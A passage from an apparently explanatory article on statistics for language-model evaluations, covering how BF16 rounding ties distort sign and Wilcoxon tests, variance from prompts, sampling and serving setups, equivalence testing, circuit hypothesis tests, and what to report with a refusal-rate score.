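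Kübler and colleagues conclude that researchers should test the direction of flips instead of their number. One 8-bit version of the model changed 8.7% of verdicts without losing accuracy, while another changed 9.0% and lost 0.8 points. Blagojevich and Sunderland reply, in effect, that every changed decision matters to the person who receives it. The right measure depends on whether the claim concerns average performance or individual verdicts. Kübler and colleagues also object that a flip rate has no principled null hypothesis, but comparing a model with itself can supply an empirical one.

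### Ties in sign and Wilcoxon tests

When scores are numbers instead of yes-or-no verdicts, researchers often use the sign test or the Wilcoxon signed-rank test. The sign test counts the prompts that improved and those that got worse, and drops ties, which are prompts whose scores did not change. McNemar's exact test is the same calculation for yes-or-no scores. With ties dropped, the test checks whether more of the remaining prompts improved or got worse, rather than how much the average score changed.

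The Wilcoxon test ranks the differences by absolute size, then adds up the ranks of the positive ones. Most software drops zero differences before ranking. An alternative, which *Differentially Private Nonparametric Hypothesis Testing* (2019) attributes to Pratt (1959), keeps the zeros in the ranking, so the other differences receive higher ranks.

Rounding can reverse the result. Suppose a grader scores responses to 100 prompts before and after an update, and all the scores are near 20. The exact scores rise by 0.02 on 80 prompts and fall by 0.25 on the other 20. BF16 values near 20 are 0.125 apart, so a rise of 0.02 has a 16% chance of becoming 0.125 and otherwise becomes 0. The table assumes that 13 of the 80 rises remain rises and 67 become ties.

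| Test | Exact scores | BF16 scores |
|---|---|---|
| Sign test | 80 up, 20 down: improvement, p < 0.001 | 13 up, 20 down: no clear difference, p = 0.30 |
| Wilcoxon test, zeros dropped | Improvement, p = 0.008 | Decline, p = 0.0005 |
| Wilcoxon test, zeros ranked | Improvement, p = 0.008 | Possible decline, p = 0.08 |
| Paired t-test of the average | Decline of 0.034, p = 0.002 | Decline of 0.034, p = 0.005 |

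The t-test gives nearly the same answer in both columns because unbiased rounding preserves the average change. The Wilcoxon test is misleading even with the exact scores, because it assumes that the differences are symmetric and these are not. *Stop Using the Wilcoxon Test* (Urbano, 2026) simulated asymmetric differences with a true average of zero. The Wilcoxon test wrongly found an effect in 12% of samples of size 50 and 63% of samples of size 500, compared with 6% and 5% for the t-test.

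As with tied rankings, the best response is to recalculate the scores at higher precision and repeat the test. If that is impossible, researchers should report the numbers of wins, losses and ties, the average change, and how the test handled zeros. They can also assign all the ties to one side and then to the other. In the example, assigning the 67 ties this way gives 80 up and 20 down, or 13 up and 87 down, so the BF16 scores cannot show whether increases or decreases are more common.

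### Prompts, seeds and serving configurations

A score can change because of the prompts, the random sampling of answers, or the serving configuration. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the first two. Adding a term for the configuration gives, approximately,

variance of the score = V_prompts / n + V_sampling / (n × k) + V_serving / m

where n is the number of prompts, k is the total number of answers to each prompt, and m is the number of configurations, each tested on all the prompts. V_serving is the variance of the whole benchmark score between configurations.

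For example, suppose V_prompts is 0.05 and V_sampling is 0.04, which is consistent with a refusal rate of 90%, and the standard deviation between configurations is 0.5 percentage points. With 1,000 prompts and one answer each, prompts and sampling contribute a standard error of 0.95 points. With 10,000 prompts and ten answers each, they contribute 0.23 points. The 0.5 points from the configuration shrink only if the evaluator tests more configurations.

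| What the evaluator repeats | What it measures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The test with new prompts | Variation across prompts, combined with sampling | Serving configuration |
| Sampling with new seeds, on the same prompts and setup | Variation across sampled answers | Prompts and serving configuration |
| A greedy run in an identical setup | Any remaining nondeterminism, often none | All three sources |
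| A greedy run with another batch size or GPU | Variation across serving configurations | Prompts and sampling |

Statistical formulas can estimate from a single set of prompts how much scores would vary with different prompts, which rerunning the same set can't show. Wang describes two models that each give the same answers on every run and score 50 and 52 on 100 true-or-false questions. Every rerun would show the same two-point lead, but a different set of 100 questions could easily reverse it.

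Wang found that when two models are compared on the same questions, the random sampling of answers usually contributes more noise than the choice of questions. On HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems, two models' scores would have to differ by about 11 points to be significantly different if their error bars are treated as independent. Pairing the models' answers by problem reduces this threshold to 8 points, and also averaging over repeated answers reduces it to between 2 and 4.

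Whether variation across prompts matters depends on the claim. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes accuracy on a fixed benchmark from accuracy on all questions of the same kind, which needs a wider interval. The report also models the variance between questions and within them. According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of this work, models averaged about 83% on two reasoning tasks but answered each question more consistently on one task than on the other.

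NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), from an international network of government AI institutes, gives similar advice. It recommends running several trials per item, reporting uncertainty and calculating in advance how many items a test needs. It also warns that batching can make outputs vary even at temperature zero. To detect faulty serving, it suggests comparing results with published scores, which could reveal a large fault but not a shift of 0.9 points. It does not cover refusal tests or tests of how models tend to behave, so safety evaluators have to adapt it.

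### Showing that two scores are close

A result that is not significant may only mean that the test was too small to detect a real difference. The minimum detectable effect is the true difference that would give a significant result 80% of the time. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) calculates it as 2.8 standard errors. In the refusal example, the standard error is 0.39 points, so the minimum detectable effect is 2.8 × 0.39, or 1.1 points.

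Equivalence tests, such as Kadadekar's, check whether the data rule out a difference larger than a margin chosen in advance. Researchers usually run two one-sided tests (TOST), one for each end of the margin. At the 5% level, the result passes if the 90% interval lies entirely inside the margin. In the refusal example, this interval runs from 0.3 to 1.5 points, so the result passes with a margin of 2 points but not 1.

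The same result can therefore be both significantly different from zero and equivalent within 2 points. In *NOLLI* (2026), a benchmark of English and Korean puzzles, four models scored significantly differently in the two languages under McNemar's test. The differences were at most 4.8 points, and all four models passed an equivalence test with a margin of 10. In a refusal test, a margin of 10 points would allow 100 more harmful responses per 1,000 requests, so evaluators should base the margin on how large a difference would be acceptable in use.

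The number of prompts needed depends mainly on the flip rate. If the true difference is zero, an 80% chance of passing requires about

n = 8.6 × flip rate / margin²

With a flip rate of 1.5% and a margin of 1 point, this comes to about 1,300 prompts. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* uses a factor of 6.2 instead of 8.6. Its formula gives each one-sided test an 80% chance of passing, but both tests have to pass, which happens only about 60% of the time. For one comparison with a flip rate of 17.7% and a margin of 2 points, the formula gives 2,730 items, but an 80% chance of passing both tests requires about 3,800.

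Some researchers report the smallest margin that their data would pass. This is useful for large tests, where even a negligible effect can be statistically significant. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) does this with more than 11,000 paired trials. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* points out that a margin calculated from the data shows which effects the test rules out, but not whether the remaining effects are acceptable.

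Equivalence tests, like McNemar's test, can miss changes that offset each other. If an update makes a model less safe and a new serving setup happens to make it refuse more often, the two effects can cancel and the comparison can pass. A claim about individual verdicts also needs a limit on the flip rate.

### Statistical tests for circuits

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) proposes tests that don't divide by the model's effect. An equivalence test counts how often the circuit scores higher than the full model on a task, which should be about half the time if the two are equivalent. An independence test checks whether the model still carries information about the task after researchers remove the circuit.

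A minimality test checks whether a circuit contains unnecessary edges. The researchers add random paths to the circuit, measure how much the output changes when they remove an added edge, and use these changes as a baseline for the circuit's own edges. Because they test many edges, they divide the significance level by the number of tests (the Bonferroni correction).

Two artificial circuits built into small models passed all three tests. Of four circuits found in trained models, the one for repeating earlier text passed independence and minimality, the Docstring circuit passed only minimality, and the IOI and Greater-than circuits passed none. The researchers also compare circuits with random ones of a chosen kind, a less demanding standard, and conclude that the four are far from random.

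The equivalence test reverses the logic of TOST by assuming equivalence from the start. A circuit passes unless the data show a difference, so passing is easier when the test uses fewer examples. The test also ignores the size of the differences, so a circuit that always scored 0.001 too low would fail, but one with large errors in both directions could pass.

Ties also complicate the test. The formula compares one half with the probability that the circuit scores strictly higher than the model. An exact copy of the model would tie on every comparison, making that probability zero, so the software has to handle ties separately. The extra ties that BF16 creates could then affect the result.

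### What to report with a score

Readers need a record of the score itself as well as a record of how the software produced a number. Suppose the laboratory in the refusal example reports the share of safety training's effect that survived the update. The model refused 400 of the 1,000 requests before safety training, so that share is (891 − 400) / (900 − 400), or 0.98.

| What to report | Example |
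|---|---|
| Raw numerator and divisor | 491 and 500 additional refusals |
| Interval, and the variation it includes | Drop of 0.9 points, 95% interval 0.1 to 1.7, for the choice of prompts only |
| Flips in both directions | 12 to compliance, 3 to refusal |
| Ties, and the rule for them | 6 grader scores exactly at the threshold, counted as refusals |
| Excluded items, and the reason | 4 of 1,004 prompts, because one run produced NaN |
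| Same-model comparison | Old model in both setups: 10 flips to compliance, 2 to refusal |
| Tests and margin | One test, chosen in advance; equivalence margin of 1 point, not met |

The number of harmful requests the model answers rose from 100 to 109, though the ratio of 0.98 makes the change look small. If the divisor were small or uncertain, the laboratory should also give Fieller's interval for the ratio.

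Excluded prompts can change the result of the test. If all four excluded prompts had changed from compliance to refusal, the flips would have been 12 to 7 and the p-value 0.36. When a prompt fails in only one run, researchers who exclude it have to drop it from both runs to keep the comparison paired.

Releasing the verdict for every prompt lets readers count the flips and repeat the tests. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was equivalent to its original. None had a numerical margin stated in advance or came with the individual results for the tasks it relied on.
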